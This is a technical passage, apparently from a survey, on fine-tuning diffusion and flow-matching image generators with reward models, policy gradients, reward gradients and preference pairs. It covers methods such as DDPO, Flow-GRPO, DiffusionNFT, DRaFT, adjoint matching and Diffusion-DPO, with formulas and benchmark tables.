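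The effects carried over to prompts outside the training set. A model fine-tuned for aesthetics on 45 animals improved nearly as much on 38 other animals, and somewhat less on everyday objects such as toasters. The model trained on three activities also got better at depicting a new one, taking an exam. Fine-tuning can therefore be useful for a service whose users' prompts aren't known in advance.

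### DPOK and the KL penalty

DDPO maximizes the reward alone. In the one-number example, this means that μ would keep rising forever, since a higher mean always brings a higher chance of exceeding 1. In 2023, Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, combined the policy gradient with a KL penalty on each denoising step, because the divergence between finished images is as hard to compute as their probabilities. For Gaussian steps with equal variance, the divergence at one step is

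‖μ_θ(x_t, c, t) − μ_base(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

The penalty is therefore a squared distance between the outputs of two networks, the base model and the one in training, so computing it requires running both. Fan and colleagues left out the part of its gradient that accounts for how a change in an early step alters the noisy samples that later steps start from. Including that part would slow training, and they found that the penalty worked well without it.

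In the one-number example, the penalty with α = 1 is μ²/2, and training stops at μ = 0.32 with an expected reward of 0.25. The tilted distribution for the same reward and α has an expected reward of 0.34. A single Gaussian with fixed variance cannot match the tilted distribution's shape, but a run of many small steps can come close.

Fan and colleagues used a policy gradient to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward. They first trained a separate model for each of four prompts and compared the results with reward-weighted training on the same number of images (20,000). The policy gradient gave higher ImageReward scores for all four prompts, and eight human raters preferred its images for both quality and match to the prompt. For the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. Fine-tuning replaced the whiskey with flowers and raised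 the score from −0.52 to 1.12.

Training on many prompts at once gave smaller gains. With 104 prompts from a captioning dataset, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and with 183 prompts from the DrawBench collection it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. The aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, hardly changed. Fan and colleagues measured these scores on the training prompts, so the results do not show how well the gains generalize to other prompts.

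### Flow-GRPO

By 2025, most leading image generators used flow matching, and two things had to change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the running averages of DDPO with a comparison inside a group. The idea comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and the advantage of image i is

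A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 get advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The baseline is always up to date, a prompt does not need to appear more than once, and there is no need to train a second network to estimate expected reward. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a group whose rewards differ only by tiny errors in the scorer gets advantages as large as those of a group with real differences.

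The other change concerns randomness. The usual flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so its steps have no usable probability ratio. Liu and colleagues converted it into a random sampler. In the flow-matching notation from before, where t runs from 1 to 0 and u is the predicted velocity, the predicted noise is ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · u, and a step of size Δ becomes

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · u − Δ · [σ_t²/(2t)] · ε̂ + σ_t · √Δ · ε

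The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes some more of the predicted noise, and the fourth replaces it with fresh noise ε. If the steps are small, these two changes balance, so the noisy samples at each level have the same distribution as with the deterministic sampler. Each step now samples from a Gaussian, so the ratios and the KL penalty can be computed as in DDPO and DPOK.

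Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a · √(t/(1−t)) and had to tune a. At a = 0.1, the images in a group were too similar and the reward rose slowly. Learning was fast at a = 0.7, and raising a to 1.0 did not help further. Higher values added so much noise that they ruined the images, and training failed because every reward was zero.

They also found that the images used for training can be rough, because they can still be ranked by how closely they match the prompt. Generating these images in 10 denoising steps, while keeping the usual 40 for the final model, made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

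Two of the three rewards were black boxes. For counting, an object detector found the objects in the image, and the reward was 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested. For written text, a text-recognition program read the image, and the reward fell with the number of letters that would have to be changed in its output to get the requested words. The third reward was PickScore. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and training included the KL penalty.

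| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, object classes absent from training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Counting 5 or 6 objects after training on 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of written text | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99, a far larger gain than the selection methods achieved on GenEval with a few candidates. The reward and the test use the same object detector, so some of the improvement could come from producing images that suit this detector. But the fine-tuned model also improved on T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations. Its score for spatial relations there rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though its score for textures fell slightly.

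### DiffusionNFT

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) points out that much of the research on reinforcement learning for flow models consists of ways to work around the missing probabilities. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't need them. It uses the ordinary training loss, as reward-weighted regression does, but also learns from bad images.

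Each image first gets a weight q between 0 and 1:

q = ½ + ½ · clip((r − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

where Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of the rewards. An average image has q = ½. Training then mixes the finished image x_0 with new noise ε, exactly as in pretraining, so the velocity that leads back to this image is u = ε − x_0. The loss compares this velocity with two predictions that lie on opposite sides of the old model's prediction u_old:

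q · ‖u_old + β(u_θ − u_old) − u‖² + (1 − q) · ‖u_old − β(u_θ − u_old) − u‖²

Here β is a constant, usually 1 or 0.1. A good image makes the first term dominate, which pulls u_θ toward the velocity that leads to the image. A bad image makes the second term dominate, which pushes u_θ the other way. Expanding the squares and minimizing gives

u_θ = u_old + (1/β) · E[(2q − 1) · (u − u_old) | x_t]

The factor 2q − 1 is the advantage, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. DiffusionNFT thus uses the same signal as Flow-GRPO but applies it to the direction toward each finished image rather than to the probability of each sampling step. The correction to u_old has the same form as the guidance terms that other methods add during sampling, but DiffusionNFT trains it into the model's weights.

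The loss depends only on the finished images and their rewards, so any sampler can produce the images, including fast deterministic ones, and the intermediate samples don't have to be stored. Deterministic samplers gave better results than random ones in Zheng and colleagues' tests, particularly with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.

DiffusionNFT started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. With GenEval as the only reward, the model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Most users would run the base model with classifier-free guidance, which scores 0.63, so their gain is smaller than the starting score of 0.24 suggests.

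The table compares Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward, with a DiffusionNFT model trained on GenEval, written text, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, a measure of the match between image and prompt. None of the models was trained on ImageReward.

| Model | Iterations | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no classifier-free guidance | – | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
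| Base, with classifier-free guidance | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on written text | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 1,700 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54, so the reward should include every quality the user cares about.

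When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad images from DiffusionNFT, the rewards collapsed almost at once, although training on good samples alone works fairly well for language models. Replacing the old model with the new one after every iteration gave fast progress and then a collapse, while updating it very slowly made training impractically long. They started with fast updates and slowed them over the run.

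### More stable updates

In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced a weakness in methods that use probability ratios to clipping. If a step's old and new means are a distance d apart and its standard deviation is σ, the logarithm of the ratio is a random number with mean −d²/(2σ²) and standard deviation d/σ. The mean is the negative of the KL divergence between the old and new steps, which clipping should control. But when that divergence is 0.005, the standard deviation is 0.1, 20 times as large, so whether an update gets clipped depends mostly on the noise the sampler drew.

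The divergence is easy to compute, because training already evaluates both means. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would move the new model further from the old one. When Ping and colleagues also blocked updates toward the old model, training collapsed, because samples beyond the threshold could no longer bring the new model back.

They also tested a different random sampler, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS). Flow-GRPO's conversion is exact only for infinitely small steps, and at realistic step sizes it leaves too much noise. With a = 0.7, a step from t = 0.5 to 0.4 leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.415 instead of 0.4, even if the network predicts the noise perfectly. CPS sets the amounts of old and new noise so that the total noise is correct at any step size.

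GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval, scored here from 0 to 100. All the fine-tuned models in the table trained on several rewards at once, including GenEval2. GRPO-Guard is an earlier attempt to fix the clipping by normalizing the ratios.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 46.8 |
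| DiffusionNFT | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 51.6 | 55.2 |

The differences between methods are much smaller than the gain from fine-tuning itself. DiffusionNFT's lead over Flow-GRPO is also modest here, which suggests that its main advantage is speed. Developers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a gap of a few points is not a good reason to choose one method over another. Flow-DPPO's more practical benefit is that it can reuse images. When Ping and colleagues trained twice on each batch, Flow-DPPO kept improving, while Flow-GRPO leveled off or got worse. Reusing images matters most when generating or scoring a sample takes a lot of compute.

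### Few-step models

Generating the training images usually takes most of the time, so a model that needs only four steps should be much faster to fine-tune. However, such a model predicts its average velocity over a long interval, from t down to some s, while the methods above need the velocity at a single point. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the average velocity without correction in Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and a related method. Each method's best GenEval2 score was lower than with an adapted version.

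The adaptation recovers the velocity u at time t from the average velocity ū:

u = ū + (t − s) · dū/dt

where the derivative follows the sample along its path. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) had already extended DiffusionNFT to models that predict average velocities. An alternative is to train a second network to predict u from the model's own images.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly. Over 200 iterations, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.78 with their version of Flow-GRPO and to 0.80 with one that multiplies the ordinary training loss by the advantage. Each iteration generated 1,152 images, so each run needed about 230,000 reward queries, and the Flow-GRPO run took about 25 hours on eight GPUs. Even with few-step models, policy gradients are therefore impractical for a reward that takes a minute to compute, unless many copies of the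 reward computation can run in parallel. DiffusionNFT-style methods generally needed the fewest iterations among those that do not differentiate the reward.

### What goes wrong in practice

The most basic problem is that a whole run gets only one score. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage. If an early step puts the cat on the wrong side of the dog, later steps that draw the cat's fur well get the same negative advantage. These errors cancel over many samples, because good fur appears in successful images too, but until then they add noise. If only one of 50 steps decided the reward, the other 49 would contribute nothing on average but would still disturb the shared weights. One response is to treat several consecutive steps as a single action. Another, the subject of *Stepwise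 Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), is to give each step its own credit.

A model trained with a policy gradient also learns nothing from a prompt on which every image fails, since all the advantages are then zero. If one image in a hundred succeeds, a group of 24 contains no success 79 percent of the time, and if one in a thousand succeeds, 98 percent of the time. Black and colleagues' base model never drew a dolphin riding a bike, and they believe that training on this prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. The model improved on it by learning from other animals on bikes. A reward with partial credit also helps. Under Liu and colleagues' counting reward, three giraffes instead of four still earn 0.75, so the model can improve before it ever gets the number right. The model also learns nothing from prompts on which every image succeeds. Liu and colleagues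 left out prompts for a single object, which the base model already got right 98 percent of the time, and used the most prompts for positions, where it was weakest.

The last problem is that the sampler used in training often differs from the one used afterwards. Flow-GRPO trains with 10 random steps, whereas users normally run 40 deterministic ones. The two samplers agree for the base model because its velocity also determines the score of the noisy samples. Zheng and colleagues argue that policy gradients adjust each step without preserving this relationship, so success with one sampler does not guarantee success with another. So far the damage seems small. When Zheng and colleagues evaluated the published Flow-GRPO models with 40 deterministic steps, they got the same 0.95 on GenEval and 0.92 on written text that Liu and colleagues had reported. Lin and colleagues ran their four-step models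 with more steps than in training and found no consistent improvement, although some individual images looked better.

A mismatch in classifier-free guidance did far more harm. Black and colleagues initially trained only the prediction made with the prompt, while the sampler combined it with the one made without it. Quality dropped quickly after the first round, probably because the guidance strength no longer suited the changed model. They fixed this by training the combined prediction at the guidance strength used in sampling. DiffusionNFT avoids the issue by dropping classifier-free guidance, which also halves the number of network evaluations per sampling step.

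## Fine-tuning with reward gradients or preference pairs

A policy gradient uses only the reward's value. If the reward is differentiable, its gradient gives the direction in which each finished sample should change, so training can require far fewer samples. Suppose a model draws x = μ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is r(x) = x. The derivative of the reward with respect to μ is 1 for every draw. At μ = 0, the policy gradient's estimate from one draw is x · x, which also averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.41.

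The gap widens as dimensions are added. Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoises latents of 16,384 numbers. For a linear reward on a Gaussian with that many dimensions, the policy gradient needs about 16,000 draws to bring the noise in its estimate down to the size of the gradient itself, while the reward gradient is exact after one. Real rewards are not linear, so the reward gradient's advantage is smaller in practice.

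### Backpropagating through the sampler

DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, treats the whole sampling run as one long function that turns the weights, the prompt and the starting noise into an image. If J_s is the derivative of step s's output with respect to its input, the chain rule gives

∇_θ r(x_0) = Σ_t (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ)ᵀ · J_{t−1}ᵀ · … · J_1ᵀ · ∇r(x_0)

Each update moves the weights in this direction. The method needs no step probabilities, so it also works with deterministic samplers.

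The main obstacle is memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the network's intermediate results for every denoising step, and Clark and colleagues used 50 steps. To reduce memory use, they used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the noisy sample at the start of each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them, so there are far fewer parameters to update. Users can also combine LoRA matrices trained on different rewards. A weighted sum of the matrices for PickScore and HPSv2 blended the two styles without further training.

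Backpropagating through all 50 steps also gave worse results than backpropagating through fewer. The gradient terms for early steps contain long products of derivatives, which can become very large. If every step stretches some direction by 10 percent, 49 steps stretch it by a factor of 107. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew with the number of steps backpropagated through, and that beyond 30 steps it was nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last step alone. Limiting the gradient's size helped but did not solve the problem.

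DRaFT-K therefore treats the noisy sample x_K as a constant and backpropagates only through the last K steps. The table shows the average HPSv2 score, which was also the training reward, after 10,000 updates.

| Steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

With K = 1, the backward pass covers only the last denoiser evaluation and needs no checkpointing. Since all steps share the same weights, an update computed from the last step also changes the other steps. The images changed substantially only when the sampler used the new weights for at least 10 to 20 steps.

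A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again in one step and includes the resulting reward gradient in the update. With two noised copies of each image, it trained about twice as fast as DRaFT-1, used about 10 percent more computation per update and reached 0.354. An earlier method, ReFL, stops sampling at a random late step, scores the clean estimate and backpropagates through that step alone. It reached 0.343.

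Some tasks that seem to need a black-box reward can use a differentiable one instead. Flow-GRPO's counting reward changes in jumps because it depends on a whole number of detected objects. But an object detector also outputs confidence scores, which vary smoothly with the pixels. Clark and colleagues trained a model to draw farmers' markets without people by rewarding it for lowering these scores for people.

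The 2023 DRaFT paper compared the method with DDPO by using each to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on the same 45 animal prompts. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, and DRaFT maximized the score more than 200 times faster. The DDPO team provided the DDPO results after repeating the experiment, because their original code for this reward had a bug. The factor of 200 is not a good guide to the difference today, because the test covers only one smooth reward and a few prompts, and policy-gradient methods have since become much faster.

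### Adjoint matching

DRaFT maximizes the reward alone, so it does not target the reward-tilted distribution. In the one-number example, the derivative is 1 for every value of the mean μ, so μ keeps rising for as long as training runs. The tilted distribution at α = 1 is a Gaussian with mean 1. A KL penalty would stop μ at 1, but in a real sampler a penalty is not enough to produce the tilted distribution if the finished image still depends on the starting noise. This dependence is strongest in DRaFT's usual sampler, DDIM without added noise.

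Adjoint matching, the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, uses the reward's gradient and does aim at the tilted distribution. It first removes the dependence on the starting noise by adding enough noise during the training runs. For a flow-matching model, with t running from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished sample, the required noise level is

σ_t = √(2t/(1−t))

Flow-GRPO's noise schedule has the same form but about half the amplitude at its preferred setting. The finished images therefore still depend partly on the starting noise, and optimizing the penalized objective does not produce exactly the tilted distribution.

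Each training round has three steps:

1. Generate images with the current model and this noise schedule, and save the noisy samples.
2. Compute g_0 = ∇r(x_0)/α for each finished image, and carry it back toward the starting noise. At each step, multiply it by the transposed derivative of the base model's denoising step. This gives a vector g_t for every noisy sample.
3. Train the model's velocity toward u_base(x_t, t) − [t/(1−t)] · g_t with a weighted squared error, treating x_t and g_t as constants.

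The target in the third step is the guided velocity from the section on gradient guidance, with g_t in place of ∇v_t(x_t)/α.

The exact derivative of the penalized objective also contains terms that come from the fine-tuned model's own correction. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that these terms average to zero at the optimum, so the method can omit them without changing the solution. This saves computation and can reduce the noise in training. The loss also treats each denoising step separately, so training doesn't backpropagate through the whole run into the weights. The method still needs a backward pass through the base model at every step, which DRaFT-1 avoids.

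They fine-tuned a flow-matching text-to-image model on ImageReward and gave each method roughly the same training time. They multiplied the reward by a constant λ, equivalent to setting α = 1/λ. The last column shows the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two images look to people. All results are for sampling without added noise.

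| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT through all 40 steps | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Full backpropagation with the KL penalty, λ = 12,500 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
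| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At λ = 12,500, adjoint matching had about the same HPSv2 score as DRaFT-1 but produced more varied images. Full backpropagation with the KL penalty used the same objective and noise schedule as adjoint matching but gained much less reward in the same time, so turning the objective into a regression made a large difference.

### The gradient that these methods share

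Policy gradients and reward gradients look like different kinds of training, but Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many methods of both kinds minimize the same loss. Apart from an optional term that keeps the model close to its previous version, the loss is

E[w_t · ‖s_θ(x_t) − (s_base(x_t) + ĝ_t)‖²]

Here s_θ is the fine-tuned model's score function, w_t is the weight for step t, and ĝ_t is an estimate of ∇v_t(x_t)/α, the gradient of the value function divided by α. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain this estimate.

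| Method | Estimate of the value gradient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward gradient at the clean estimate | Biased at noisy steps |
| DRaFT-K | Reward gradient at the finished image, carried back through the last K steps | No signal for earlier steps |
| Adjoint matching | Reward gradient at the finished image, carried back through the base model | A backward pass at every step |
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | Reward of the finished image times the noise drawn at that step | High variance |

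The last row is the policy gradient. Averaged over many runs, the reward times the noise is proportional to the gradient, as in the one-number example, where x · x averages to 1.

The gradient at the clean estimate is most biased in the early, noisy steps. The policy gradient is unbiased, but for a fixed number of runs its variance is highest in the late steps. Lee and colleagues point out that existing methods often compensate by giving little weight to the steps where their gradient estimates are unreliable, so the model learns little from those steps.

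When the computing budget is small, estimating the value gradient by looking only a few steps ahead can be more accurate than using unbiased estimates from complete runs. The evidence is a two-dimensional test with three clusters and a linear reward, where the exact gradient is known.

For black-box rewards, Lee and colleagues started from TempFlow-GRPO, a version of Flow-GRPO that reduces variance by generating several continuations from the same noisy sample. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward and generated continuations only at the four noisiest steps, because the early steps determine which objects appear and where. The model scored 0.97 on GenEval, the same as TempFlow-GRPO, with an estimated one-fifth of the training compute. The estimate is approximate because they reconstructed TempFlow-GRPO's progress from a published graph and left out the time spent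 computing rewards. PickScore fell slightly, from 22.67 to 22.28.

For the aesthetic score, also treated as a black box, a different allocation worked best, with more continuations in the later steps but none in the last one, where the estimate was still too noisy to be worth the computation. How best to allocate training computation therefore depends on which part of the run determines the reward.

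VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB fine-tune a model on a differentiable reward by following the reward's gradient at the clean estimate. Modified versions of both methods instead use the gradient at the finished image for every step, without backpropagating through the sampler, and give the noisy steps more weight. They were tested with HPSv2.1 as the reward and prompts from GenEval, so the model had to get the objects right as well as make attractive images. Reward rose much faster than with the original methods on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the base model. Reweighting the steps alone did not produce this gain.

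This result is surprising, because ignoring the sampler's derivatives is a crude approximation. Scoring a real image seems to matter more than tracing exactly how it depends on each noisy sample. Earlier tests had mostly used aesthetic rewards, which depend less on the early steps and so hid the problem with the clean estimate. The original VGG-Flow had a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift, but it needed about twice the memory because it trains an additional network to correct the gradient, even though that network's output was negligible.

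### Training on pairs without a reward

Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models, and learns from pairs of images in which a person preferred one to the other. It never evaluates a reward during training, so the framework of Lee and colleagues does not cover it. Lai and colleagues explain that learning from pairs removes the need to train a separate reward model or to generate new samples for every update.

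DPO starts by solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

r(x, c) = α · log[p_tilt(x|c)/p_base(x|c)] + α · log Z(c)

Any model p_θ can take the place of p_tilt, and the formula then gives the reward for which that model would be the ideal result. Inserting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels Z(c), because both images share the same prompt. For a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l, the loss is

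−log σ(α · [log(p_θ(x_w|c)/p_base(x_w|c)) − log(p_θ(x_l|c)/p_base(x_l|c))])

These are probabilities of finished images, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out how Diffusion-DPO gets around this:

1. Replace the probability of the image with the probabilities of whole denoising runs that end at it, and average over those runs.
2. Move this average outside the function −log σ. Because the function is convex, the result is an upper bound on the loss, and training can use one random step at a time.
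3. Create the noisy samples by adding noise to the two images, which is easy, instead of working out which runs of the model could have produced them.

The step probabilities then turn into denoising errors. Let e_θ(x) be the squared error when the model predicts the noise added to image x, and let e_base(x) be the base model's error on the same noisy image. Up to a weight for each step, which goes into the constant κ together with α and the number of steps, the loss is

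−log σ(κ · [(e_θ(x_l) − e_base(x_l)) − (e_θ(x_w) − e_base(x_w))])

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the bracketed term as how much more the fine-tuned model improves on the base model for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Computing it requires adding noise to both images and running each model once on each noisy image.

The loss depends only on this relative improvement. With κ = 1,000, it starts at 0.69. If the error on the preferred image falls by 0.001 and the error on the rejected image stays the same, the loss drops to 0.31. But if the errors rise by 0.001 on the preferred image and 0.003 on the rejected one, the loss drops further, to 0.13, although the model has become worse at denoising both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) adds a safeguard to Diffusion-DPO and two related methods. The safeguard improved PickScore, HPSv2 and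 ImageReward, and the aesthetic score stayed the same or rose slightly.

For Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, training LoRA matrices for only 4,000 and 2,000 updates respectively. In a study with 128 captions and about three votes per comparison, people preferred images from the fine-tuned version of each model. These images were generally more attractive and had better spelling. About 380 votes are enough to detect a clear preference but not a difference of a few percentage points.

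Later measurements with learned preference models show moderate gains. On 500 prompts, *ToPO* (2026) found that Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's PickScore from 21.87 to 22.26 and its ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.93. The aesthetic score hardly changed, from 5.36 to 5.37.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves out

Much of this work uses the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset, which contains 851,293 pairs after ties are removed. *Linear-DPO* (2026) notes that the dataset's images come from early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The pairs therefore compare images that a stronger model would rarely produce, and none compare that model's own best outputs. Training also moves the model's outputs further from the dataset, so the rejected images don't include its new mistakes. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* identifies this mismatch as a cause of over-optimization.

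*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) measured the effect by comparing DPO on the fixed dataset with DPO on pairs that the model generated during training. The table shows how often, in percent, images from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher than the original model's. The first row is for ordinary training on only the preferred images.

| Training | PickScore | HPS | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
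|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred images only, fixed dataset | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 |
| DPO, fixed dataset | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| DPO, newly generated pairs | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 |

New pairs improved results on every measure, but they must be judged immediately. In practice, this usually requires a learned preference model, so the user loses one of DPO's main advantages, which is not needing such a model.

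On the fixed dataset, imitating the preferred images worked about as well as DPO by two measures and clearly better by the other three. But imitation isn't a good general substitute for DPO. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) also found that imitation greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse, probably because the dataset's images are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's but not as good as SDXL's. DPO can still improve SDXL because it learns from the difference between two images, and neither has to be better than the model's own.

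DPO does not always help, however. In experiments by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, it slightly lowered the base model's HPSv2 score, from 17.9 to 17.3, while every method that used the reward's gradient raised it. Policy-gradient studies offer little further evidence. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, left DPO out of its comparisons because DPO learns from existing preferences instead of reward queries.

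Variants of Diffusion-DPO can use other kinds of feedback. Diffusion-KTO needs only a good-or-bad label for each image, which suits a service that collects likes but never shows two images side by side. Other variants assign separate preferences to different denoising steps, because a person may prefer one image for its composition, which the early steps determine, even though its details are worse.

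## Comparing reward gained and computing cost, and using both methods

In 2023, Black and colleagues compared gradient guidance with policy-gradient fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the LAION aesthetic score as the reward and "wolf" as the prompt. They generated 50 images with each method and timed them on an A100 GPU. The table gives the average scores with their standard errors.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Time per image |
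|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.95 ± 0.03 | 4 seconds |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 ± 0.05 | almost 2 minutes |
| DDPO after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 ± 0.03 | 4 seconds |

DDPO gained 0.68 points and universal guidance gained 0.19. The gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. But the standard error covers only the randomness among images for this one prompt, not the choice of prompt or settings. "Wolf" is one of the 45 animals in DDPO's training prompts for this reward, which gives DDPO a small advantage. The guidance settings matter more, because Black and colleagues used the ones recommended for matching the style of a reference picture and changed only the scorer, to the aesthetic predictor. Bansal and colleagues had needed guidance scales between 6 and 20,000 for different scorers, so a scale meant for style could easily be far from the best one for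 aesthetics.

The comparison also doesn't equalize computation. It leaves out the 20,000 images that DDPO generated during training, and each guided image took two minutes, in which the base model could have produced about 29 images. The standard error implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so if they are roughly Gaussian, the best of 29 would average about 6.4. Universal guidance probably did worse than best-of-N would have done in the same time. The test is good evidence against this version of guidance with these settings, but weak evidence against steering during sampling in general. By 2026, RadAG had raised the aesthetic score by 1.2 points while only tripling the sampling time, though on a different model and different prompts.

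### Newer comparisons

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2 as the reward and 1,000 prompts. FreeDoM and DyMO guide sampling with the reward's gradient. The ε-greedy method searches for better noise, with four candidates in each of 20 rounds. DanceGRPO fine-tunes with group-relative policy gradients, much like Flow-GRPO. HyperAlign is a hybrid that uses the reward's gradient to train a second network. This network takes the prompt and the current noisy sample as input and produces a small LoRA weight change for the next denoising step.

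| Method | HPSv2, SD 1.5 | Time | HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2500 | 3 s | 0.3072 | 15 s |
| Best-of-20 | – | – | 0.3114 | 300 s |
| ε-greedy search | 0.2737 | 250 s | 0.3115 | 1,100 s |
| FreeDoM | 0.2779 | 120 s | 0.2970 | 240 s |
| DyMO | 0.2944 | 162 s | 0.3004 | 300 s |
| DanceGRPO | 0.2925 | 3 s | 0.3527 | 15 s |
| HyperAlign | 0.2957 | 5 s | 0.3611 | 20 s |

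Every method used 50 denoising steps, but the methods differed in time per image and training computation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DyMO scored slightly higher than DanceGRPO but took 54 times as long. On FLUX, both gradient-guided methods lowered the reward whose gradient they followed, while DanceGRPO's gain was about 11 times that of best-of-20.

If the scores for one prompt are roughly Gaussian, best-of-20's small gain on FLUX implies a standard deviation of only about 0.002 between images. DanceGRPO's gain is then about 20 standard deviations, and no practical number of unguided samples would include an image that good. Fine-tuning must therefore have produced images that the base model practically never makes, rather than just making its best images more common.

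However, some of the rival methods did suspiciously badly. AlignProp, which fine-tunes with the reward's gradient, scored 0.2501 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same as the base model. Clark and colleagues had raised this score from 0.27 to 0.35 with a similar method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The ranking also depends on the measure. On FLUX, DanceGRPO lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.265 to 0.234, while DyMO raised it to 0.271.

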